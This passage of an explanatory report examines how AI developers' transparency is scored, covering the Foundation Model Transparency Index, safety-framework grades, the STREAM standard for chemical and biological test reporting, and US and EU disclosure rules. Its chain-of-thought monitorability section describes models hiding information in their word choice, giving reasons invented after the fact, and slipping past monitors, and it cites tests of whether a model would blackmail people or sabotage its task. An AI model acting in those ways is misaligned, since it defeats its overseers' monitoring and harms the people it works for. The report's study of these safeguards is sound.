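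Even among the nine, the averages don't show how much individual scores changed. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29. Mistral's fall coincided with a switch from an open-weight to a closed-weight flagship model and a change in who wrote the report.

Still, some companies clearly did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta used to disclose how many chips it trained on but now gives only the chip type and the total hours. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

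So several major developers did become less transparent, but the decline was probably much smaller than 17 points. Measuring it properly would require scoring the 2024 disclosures again under the 2025 criteria.

The rise from 37 to 58 the year before should also be read with caution. In 2023 the team looked only for information that was already public. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The public did learn more, but largely because the team had requested the information.

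### Who writes the report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports were written by the index team averaged 25. This is partly because some of the information is unlikely to be public unless a company discloses it for the index. For example, hardly any developer would otherwise publish an organisation chart with the share of staff in each team. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports got a point.

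The companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a change log, which the team could find without the companies' help. Companies with their own reports met an average of 4.6 of these indicators, while the others met 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

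The agent's results suggest that a careful human team can miss public information on 13 indicators per company, so some public disclosures are hard for anyone but a very persistent reader to find. The team gave credit for them anyway.

A score therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into the index. IBM, for example, formatted almost all its answers like the samples. This is a serious weakness in a ranking by academics, because a company can refuse to take part. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by requiring every developer to fill in the same form.

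### What a point stands for

A company can often get a point by disclosing that it does not do something. If it has no whistleblower policy and says so, it meets the indicator on whistleblower policies. This makes sense for an index of transparency, since the public has learned something useful. But IBM got roughly 16 of its 95 points this way, including points for stating that it used no customer data in training, has no figures on how much people use its models, and does not coordinate evaluations with any government.

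This can mislead even the people who run the index. Wan and colleagues name Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI as the three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their safeguards work. But IBM said it does not measure risk before applying its safeguards, because the model at that stage is unsuitable for the usual tests. The scorers accepted this explanation and awarded the point under an exception in the criteria, although only two companies had published such an evaluation.

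The published method also has no step for checking whether a disclosure is true. IBM reported that Granite 3.0 8B trained for 120 days on 768 Nvidia H100 chips and used 832,102 chip-hours. But running 768 chips continuously for 120 days would take about 2.2 million chip-hours. There may well be an innocent explanation, such as long pauses in training or many of the chips doing other work. IBM still got the points for duration and hardware, because the criteria require each figure but not an explanation of how they fit together. The consistency check that Belfield proposed would have revealed the discrepancy.

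To the team's credit, anyone can find such things. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports for all 13 companies, and the two used here give the answer, the mark and the reason for each indicator. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and publishing the reports also helps with this possible conflict of interest. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and state that they did not affect the scores.

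All-or-nothing marks also hide differences in quality. IBM and Anthropic each got one point for the indicator on risk evaluation. IBM reported seven numbers from one test, covering categories such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse. None is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists dozens of results for the same indicator, including a trial on acquiring biological weapons, hacking exercises, and tests of whether the model would blackmail people or sabotage its task.

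Other scorers use finer scales. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Dublin research group AIAL graded Anthropic's public summary of that model's training data, with separate marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. In the section on general information, the marks ranged from 48 for clarity to 100 for consistency. Graded rubrics for safety documents work similarly.

Finally, every indicator has the same weight. Disclosing how much water it used to train a model earns a developer as much credit as publishing the results of its risk evaluations. Only ten of the 100 indicators are in the two groups on risks and built-in safeguards, so a developer could meet none of them and still score 90.

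The choice of indicators changes the ranking a great deal. On those ten indicators alone, IBM stays first, but OpenAI rises from seventh place to joint second with Anthropic, while Writer falls from second to sixth. Writer met four of the ten and OpenAI met seven, so using the total score to measure safety disclosure would wrongly suggest that Writer is twice as open as OpenAI about the dangers of its model.

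Some comparisons are less sensitive to the weights. Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, plus 13 that OpenAI missed, so it would score higher under most weightings. By contrast, Google beat Amazon by only 41 to 39, and the two differed on 18 indicators, with Google meeting ten of them and Amazon eight. A modest change in the weights could reverse their order.

### The indicators that help to check risk claims

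An outsider who wants to check a risk claim needs to know what the developer tested, how, with what result, and who else was involved. About 13 of the indicators directly concern this information.

| What the developer must disclose | Companies that met it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | 0 |
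| Risks it considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside evaluators before release, with terms and payments | 2 |
| Parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Safeguards added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Which risks each safeguard addresses | 5 |
| Effect of the safeguards | 3 |
| Code and prompts for measuring that effect again | 0 |
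| Risk thresholds | 7 |

Companies were fairly willing to list things but much less willing to publish evidence. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published test results for those risks when they released the model. By comparison, 12 companies published capability results. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results might help somebody sue, which would explain the difference.

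A few other indicators are less directly relevant. One covers whether the developer discloses its policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith, and others cover bug bounties and incident reporting. They belong to a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, where the average score was 43% and four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored zero.

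Developers sometimes miss a point because they are cautious. The indicator on repeating risk tests requires a developer to release the code and prompts for all of its tests. IBM met it because its only test uses a public set of prompts. Anthropic got no point because it keeps some tests private. It explained that their contents could be dangerous and that published tests might end up in training data. The criteria give no credit for sharing hazardous material with a regulator or a vetted assessor instead. The requirement is also in some tension with train-test overlap, because publishing a test makes future models more likely to train on it.

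The indicator on outside evaluators is better designed. To earn the point, a developer has to name its evaluators and disclose any payments and the terms of their work, such as who controls publication. Anthropic named several, including Apollo Research, Eleos AI Research and Deloitte, but did not earn the point. Wan and colleagues do not say which companies earned it, but their totals for the group rule out all except IBM and Writer.

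IBM disclosed that it pays two security companies to attack its models before release and that they send their results directly to IBM. It also gives two leaderboards early access and can choose not to publish its results there after seeing them. An outside evaluation on these terms is fairly weak evidence that a model is safe, since the public might never have heard about a bad result. Readers can judge the strength of that evidence because IBM disclosed the terms.

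## How is the quality of safety disclosures graded?

A yes-or-no indicator shows that a developer published information about a risk, but not whether an outsider could assess that information. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but no sample question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or for planning, or how detailed an answer had to be. An indicator such as "publishes the results of its biological tests" would still be met.

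Researchers have built scales with more grades than yes or no for companies' safety frameworks, reports on chemical and biological tests, and disclosures about models' written reasoning. None of these scales fully measures quality, and two scorers are less likely to agree on a fine grade than on a coarse one.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) grades the frameworks of 12 companies. It excludes system cards and research papers, partly because some companies publish far more of these than others, and partly because a paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped.

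The grading uses 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risk, and governance. Each criterion gets one of seven grades (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%). A 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, a 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and a 100 means it could hardly be better. Firm wording such as "we will" earns a higher grade than "we may consider".

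One researcher graded the first three headings and another graded governance. Two more then reviewed all the grades. They did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that had also helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, and nothing suggests that they favoured G42, but a regulator would probably want someone else to grade that framework.

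Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with industries that have managed risk for decades. The last four columns of the table show how they graded commitments to disclose.

| Company | Overall | Telling the public about risks | Describing governance | Sharing information with peers and governments | Sharing evaluation results |
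|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
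| Magic | 11% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Commitments to tell the public about risks scored between 10% and 75%. OpenAI got 75% for promising to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its tests, its results in each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. Google DeepMind got 25% because it names the capabilities it tracks but does not commit to publishing system cards. All 12 companies scored zero on a related criterion, a commitment not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

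xAI also got 75%, which is harder to explain. The results attribute this score to xAI clearly stating which risks it covers, but Amazon, G42 and Meta got only 50% for listing their risks and promising documentation such as model cards. The same passage first refers to three companies that commit to ongoing disclosure of their risk assessments, then lists four with 75%. The detailed notes may give a better reason, but the boundary between 50% and 75% is evidently a matter of judgment.

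The overall score is a poor measure of transparency because the disclosure criteria carry very little weight. The group of criteria on informing the public, describing governance and sharing information makes up 5% of the governance heading, or 1.25% of the total. The group on evaluation results makes up another 1.25%. A company could therefore go from 0 to 100% on both groups and gain only 2.5 points overall. If the companies were ranked on the first group alone, Anthropic and G42 would tie for first with 72%, and OpenAI would fall from second to fifth.

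Stelling and colleagues also state that they grade whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company would still score well if it defined a capability threshold precisely but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or if it promised an outside audit but hired a weak auditor.

The grades also go out of date when companies rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's 34% is for a version it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that oversee risk, but the next one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered a governance grade as a result, although they cannot tell whether anything changed inside the company.

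### Reports on chemical and biological tests

The STREAM standard applies to what developers report about tests they have already run. It comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, who consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure a model's chemical and biological capabilities. There are 28 criteria in six groups:

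- Relevance (3 criteria): which threat the test is about, which scores would suggest or rule out a worrying capability, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and grading (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and, unless the test is multiple choice, who or what graded the answers and how consistently.
- Elicitation, meaning the effort to draw out everything the model can do (3): the version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.
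- Performance (3): the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.
- Comparison (5): how human experts scored, who they were and how they worked, or else a reason for leaving humans out and some other point of comparison.
- Interpretation (5): the conclusion, the results that would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results before launch, and any notable disagreements.

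A report gets 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion. To earn half a point, it must include everything on a list of minimum information. To earn the full point, it must also include all or most of a longer list. On uncertainty, for example, a report earns half a point for a 95% confidence interval labelled as such. For the full point, it must also include the number of runs and present the interval in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

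McCaslin and colleagues effectively set a pass mark too. They consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. They designed the half points to give developers some credit for honest but incomplete efforts.

STREAM is more lenient about hazardous details than the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives no credit for sharing them privately. A developer can leave these details out of its report if it states that it showed them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party attests to them. STREAM is stricter in requiring the information to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

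Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Only one analyst did the first round for Gemini. The team also sent the draft grades to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so the exercise did not test whether people who hadn't worked on the standard could use it.

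No report came close to the pass mark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a test with long answers. Reporting on the best-reported test met 11 of 23 criteria for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Reed and colleagues found that a report combining the best practices from all three would fully meet 8 of 23 criteria, partly meet 8 and miss 7, scoring 12 points out of 23. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, but they are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was already improving.

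OpenAI's system card reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation made later, but readers had no way to learn from the system card that the easier version might be hiding an improvement.

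Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which favors the model in that comparison. Google's report therefore told readers that Gemini had improved but not that it may match experts, which gives a very different impression of the risk.

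None of the three reports gave a sample question, fully described elicitation, or stated which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission is probably the most serious, because a developer that hasn't stated which results would change its conclusion can explain away any result.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could run a badly designed test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also offer preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, such as the invented trial with 60 novices described earlier, but the first version of the standard does not grade them.

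### Disclosures about chain of thought

Developers can watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, and monitorability is the degree to which this works. Monitorability seems to be getting worse, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less monitorable than earlier ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators to track such changes.

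| Indicator | Question | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Does the model still need to reason in text? | The raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders |
| Naturalness | Can a person read the reasoning? | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4, for several types of task |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect how the model reached its answer? | Scores on a set of tests, before and after the later stages of training |
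| Detection | Does monitoring catch harmful behaviour? | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor |
| Uplift | Does reading the reasoning help? | The monitor's performance with the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both |

The order matters because each condition depends on the ones before it. A monitor can't read reasoning that the model no longer writes, and legible reasoning is of little use if it is misleading. Faithfulness needs several tests because it can fail in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and make up the reasons afterwards, so testers check whether the text mentions a factor they know influenced the answer. The model may not rely on the written reasoning to reach its answer, so testers alter the text and check whether the answer gets worse. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the text should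 make the model perform worse.

If a monitor caught 60% of harmful actions by looking at the actions alone and 85% when it could also read the reasoning, the "uplift" would be 25 percentage points. This use of the term is unrelated to biological uplift studies.

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and marked each indicator as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or not reported. They gave all three companies full disclosure on uplift and partial disclosure on the other four indicators.

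Companies with the same mark can differ in what they disclose. "Partial" typically means that a company covers only one domain or method, publishes in a research paper instead of a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all marked as partial on faithfulness, although the first two report evaluations in their system cards and Google DeepMind has discussed the subject only in separate research. On naturalness, Google DeepMind gets the same mark as the others even though it already uses the proposed kind of legibility score.

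The full marks on uplift also look generous. The indicator requires results for monitors that see the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both, but Davies and Bearman describe Anthropic as comparing only monitors with and without access to the reasoning. By their own marks, no company has fully reported more than one of the five indicators, yet they conclude that reporting all five is feasible because each has been reported by at least one company.

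Davies and Bearman used a separate scale, from 1 to 5, to choose the indicators. They rated 21 candidates on how informative they are, whether a good way to measure them exists, whether outsiders can verify them, how easily a developer can collect the data, and how likely developers are to agree. For each condition, they generally chose the candidate with the highest total. They acknowledge that they defined only the end points of the scale, so a 2, 3 or 4 depends on the scorer's judgment.

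A second scorer could have changed the list. The detection indicator got 19 points out of 25, and the runner-up, reports of real incidents in which a model got past its monitor, got 18. The two differ only in the rating for whether a good way to measure them exists, where detection got a 3 and real incidents got a 2. Neither rating is defined. If a second scorer had given incidents one more point, the two would have tied.

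Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to the developer, so that companies can use the best method available and have less opportunity to tune a model to one benchmark. As a result, two companies' legibility scores may not be comparable, which is already a problem with current disclosures. This may be acceptable for scoring transparency, but it isn't for deciding which model is easier to monitor.

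### Would another scorer give the same grade?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who grade the same thing independently reach the same result. The simplest measure is the share of grades on which they agree, but this can be misleading. Suppose that Ana and Ben each mark 20 criteria as met or unmet:

| | Ben: met | Ben: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: met | 2 | 2 |
| Ana: unmet | 2 | 14 |

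They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But both of them mark most criteria as unmet, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Each marks 20% as met, so by chance they would both say "met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "unmet" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% in total. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

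A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Ana and Ben had each marked half the criteria as met, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Correcting for chance matters for safety disclosures because so many grades are low. Ana and Ben agreed on only two of the six criteria that either of them considered met. For scales with more steps, a weighted kappa can count a disagreement between 50% and 75% as smaller than one between 0% and 90%.

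None of the three instruments comes with a figure for how closely independent scorers agree. Davies and Bearman acknowledge this and add that they did not have several people score independently. They did ask about ten researchers whether the top scores seemed reasonable, but people who see a proposed score may well accept it. Stelling and colleagues, who reviewed the safety frameworks, write that they repeated the process until few disagreements remained, which is weak evidence of what a new team would find.

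Five people tried out a late draft of STREAM on two system cards. McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the wording but did not report how far the five had agreed. Reed and colleagues were best placed to calculate Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between graders, because two of them had graded most of the tests independently, but their paper does not report it. This is a little awkward because STREAM itself requires developers to report such a statistic when human experts grade a model's answers.

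The scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed 89.4% of the time, which would be a kappa of roughly 0.75 if both awarded points at the provisional average rate of 31%. They had only two possible marks, which makes agreement easier than it would be on a scale of seven grades. It is not known whether people can agree nearly as well with seven, and this matters more if a difference of one grade can decide whether a developer passes.

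Some graders publish their reasons, so a company that disagrees with a grade can at least see what to dispute. Stelling and colleagues give quotations and an explanation for each of their 780 grades, and Reed and colleagues also publish their reasoning.

### Promises and disclosures

Stelling and colleagues grade what a company says it will disclose, whereas the other two instruments apply to what it has disclosed. A company's score for its commitments can differ greatly from the quality of its actual disclosures. xAI got 75% for its commitment to tell the public about risks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Google DeepMind got 25% for the same kind of commitment, yet in October 2026 it published a report on Gemini 4 Argon with detailed results on legibility, monitoring and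 uplift, including the unfavorable finding that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

A grade for promises is still useful because a regulator can give it before a model or its system card exists, in time to decide whether a developer may start a training run. But it rewards confident wording, and a company that expects to be held to its word has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A grade for disclosures is better evidence of what outsiders can examine, but it usually comes with the model or later, and it doesn't cover models that the developer never documents.

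A scorer could grade a disclosure against both the developer's own promises and STREAM. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for deployment. A scorer could use those items as a checklist for its next system card, and use STREAM to judge whether the part on biological tests contains enough detail for anyone to check.

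## Where does a level of disclosure already decide something?

A few existing rules attach consequences to how much a developer discloses, whereas the indexes and grading scales described so far have no legal force. One of these rules uses the word "threshold".

### Selling language models to the US government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, with two principles for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. The models should answer factual questions truthfully, and they should be politically neutral. Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and the document's official number is M-26-04. Its "Minimum Threshold for LLM Transparency"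 consists of four things that agencies must request from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model card, system card or data card, which often includes a summary of the training process, the risks and mitigations, and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or a developer guide
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough

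This is a low threshold. Vought expects a card to cover "all essential information" but doesn't define "essential", so an agency can easily check that a card exists but has no standard for judging it. Google's system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would meet the threshold despite its low STREAM score. Grok 4 would have failed because xAI released it without a card, but xAI could have passed by writing a short one.

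An agency can also apply an optional "Threshold for Enhanced LLM Transparency" if its planned use of the model calls for more information, for example because the public will use the model. The agency might then ask about the model's system prompts, the results and methods of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made. It can also ask which training took place outside the United States and what the developer changed to comply with foreign regulations. These requests should focus on the two principles, so the memorandum is not a tool for managing catastrophic risk. It mentions red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, only as a way to find bias.

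In the memorandum, Vought requires agencies to ask vendors for a minimum level of disclosure, but he also tells them to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

A materiality clause gives these requests some force. Agencies should identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. According to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a guide for contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum bans no particular model, but vendors that fall short could face suspension from federal contracting or liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Vendors therefore have more reason to be truthful here than in a voluntary index.

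This transparency threshold acts as a gate rather than a trigger or an exemption, though it controls access to only one customer. Disclosure alone doesn't get a vendor through, because the agency also has to decide whether the model follows the two principles. A vendor that fully documented a partisan model would still fail. GovExec's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI* mentions experts who worry that this second test could harm free speech.

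The disclosure requirement doesn't apply to national security systems or to AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative work. Agencies also don't have to apply it to models they acquire under a free, open-source licence, although they should still examine those models before use. Vendors are often resellers, which can pass on only what the developer is willing to share.

### From memorandum to contract

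Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy put the memorandum into practice through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers. The letter includes a clause for new contracts that is considerably stricter than Vought's minimum.

The contractor must supply the documents, which have to cover the system's known risks, limitations and data handling, and keep them up to date for the whole contract at no extra cost. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes that could affect the model's accuracy, neutrality or safety, and verify every year that the system still complies. On request, the contractor must describe the system prompts, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

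The clause makes compliance a condition of payment and sets out what happens if a contractor falls short:

1. The department sends a written notice of non-compliance.
2. The contractor gets a fixed period to submit and carry out a plan for correcting the problem, which can include additional testing.
3. If that fails, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or end the contract.

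The contractor has to describe the characteristics of the data only "where reasonably knowable", and a reseller could use that wording to justify giving little detail. The department also excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research. It promised further guidance on these contracts.

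The letter is evidence that an agency has written disclosure into its contract terms, but not that any vendor has lost a contract or a payment over it. The department was still working from the original memorandum in May 2026. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless the budget office's director decides otherwise. It may therefore end before there is much experience to learn from.

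### Open-source models in the EU

Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, offers an exemption to developers of general-purpose models who meet two conditions. They must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and they must publish its parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and how to use it.

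Such a developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model, or separate documentation for companies that build the model into their products. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer from outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Keeping these duties makes sense, because people can't tell from the weights what a model was trained on.

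The exemption mostly removes duties to provide information, which seemed defensible in principle. But what the developer publishes doesn't fully replace the documentation it no longer has to write. Anyone who downloads the weights can test the model, but they can't recover the results of the developer's own tests or find out how the model was trained. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, described OpenAI's gpt-oss models as having open weights and a permissive licence "but minimal disclosure otherwise". A model like that could come close to meeting the exemption's conditions while its developer withheld most of the information about it.

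The exchange looks less odd given that the exemption is partly a way to support open-source models, which the Commission says can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

The exemption for open-source models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, being transparent and open-source isn't enough to excuse such a model's developer from the other obligations. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have it, or monitor how they use it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, like developers of closed ones.

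Compute largely determines where the exemption ends. The Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose from about 10^23 operations, and the Act presumes systemic risk from 10^25. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B falls between these thresholds. A developer whose model exceeds the upper threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that the risk still exists and needs managing.

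### Comparing a new model with a known one

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, contains a narrower kind of exemption for models with systemic risk. If a company's new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question or publish a summary of its report on the model.

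*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for the smaller models.

A model can serve as the reference for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

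- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, among other characteristics.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

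The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company also must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the two models that could materially increase the risk.

Under the Code, disclosure matters for visibility, meaning whether a company knows enough about a model. The Code assumes that a company has visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another developer's model only if the company has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. Downloading the parameters alone is therefore not enough for the Code to assume visibility. A company could still argue that it knows enough about the other developer's model, but it would have to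 allow for what it doesn't know by including "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

Suppose a reference model scored 60% on a test of hacking skills. A company that knows exactly how the test was run could use 60% as the limit for its own model. If it knew only that the true figure was between 55% and 65%, it would have to use something like 55%. (These numbers are invented, and the Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.) The less the company knows, the harder it is to qualify. One advantage over a fixed pass mark is that a small gap in information has only a small effect.

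This is an unusual transparency threshold, though, because the information has to reach the company that wants the exemption rather than the public or a regulator. A company that uses its own model as the reference can meet the visibility condition without disclosing anything new, and if it uses a rival's model, the rival makes the disclosure while the company seeking the exemption benefits. A company that qualifies can also publish less than before, so the exemption may reduce what the public learns about the smaller models in a family.

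The exemption can also lapse. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or to complete the parts of the process it skipped.

### A voluntary ladder

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues developed in a community hosted by the Linux Foundation, ranks models by which parts of their development are publicly available. It divides a release into 17 components and groups them into three classes, each including everything in the class below it. The last column comes from *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation by one of the community's chairs.

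| Class | Required components | What users can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use and modify the model, and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling | The above, plus evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model | Understand the training process and check benchmark claims |
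| I, Open Science | The above, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper, and weights from earlier stages of training | Analyse and audit the whole process, and reproduce a similar model |

White and colleagues prefer classes to a calculated index because a developer can see which components it still has to release. A class also has a definite meaning, unlike a total score. The disadvantage is that one missing component can keep a developer out of a class, whatever else it has released. A developer that released all its code and training data but no data card would not even reach Class III.

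The step from Class III to Class II matters most to anyone who wants to check a developer's claims. White and colleagues acknowledge that a Class III release isn't transparent enough to confirm all of them. With a Class II release, users can rerun the evaluations themselves, which few of the companies in Stanford's index made possible. But the framework lets the developer choose the evaluations, so a model could reach Class I without any test for dangerous capabilities.

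The framework also measures more than disclosure, because it requires components to have open licences. BLOOM, a language model from a large research collaboration, came with public weights, but its licence restricts how people may use it, so White and colleagues classify it as "source-available" instead of open. Their 2024 version exempts training datasets, which can have any licence or none. Le Hors states the rule without that exemption.

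Reaching a class has no legal consequences, but it entitles the developer to display a badge next to its model. It could have practical consequences if a customer or regulator required a particular class. In its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), OpenUK, a British organisation for open technology, describes the meaning of "open source" in AI as unresolved and considers it probably better to measure openness component by component. This suggests there may be some demand for the framework's approach.

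### Who decides whether a developer has reached the level?

The most important practical difference between these arrangements is who judges the disclosure and what they look at.

| Arrangement | Role | Who judges | What they look at | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Gate | The agency buying the model | Documents from the vendor | It may lose a contract or payment |
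| Article 53(2) | Exemption | The developer, subject to enforcement by the Commission | The licence and what is public | The ordinary documentation duties apply |
| Code of Practice | Exemption | The company itself, subject to assessment by the AI Office | Its knowledge of the reference model, and benchmark scores | Outside evaluation and published summaries may be necessary |
| Model Openness Framework | Gate to a badge | The developer, with disputes from the community | A list of components and their licences | It gets a lower class or none |

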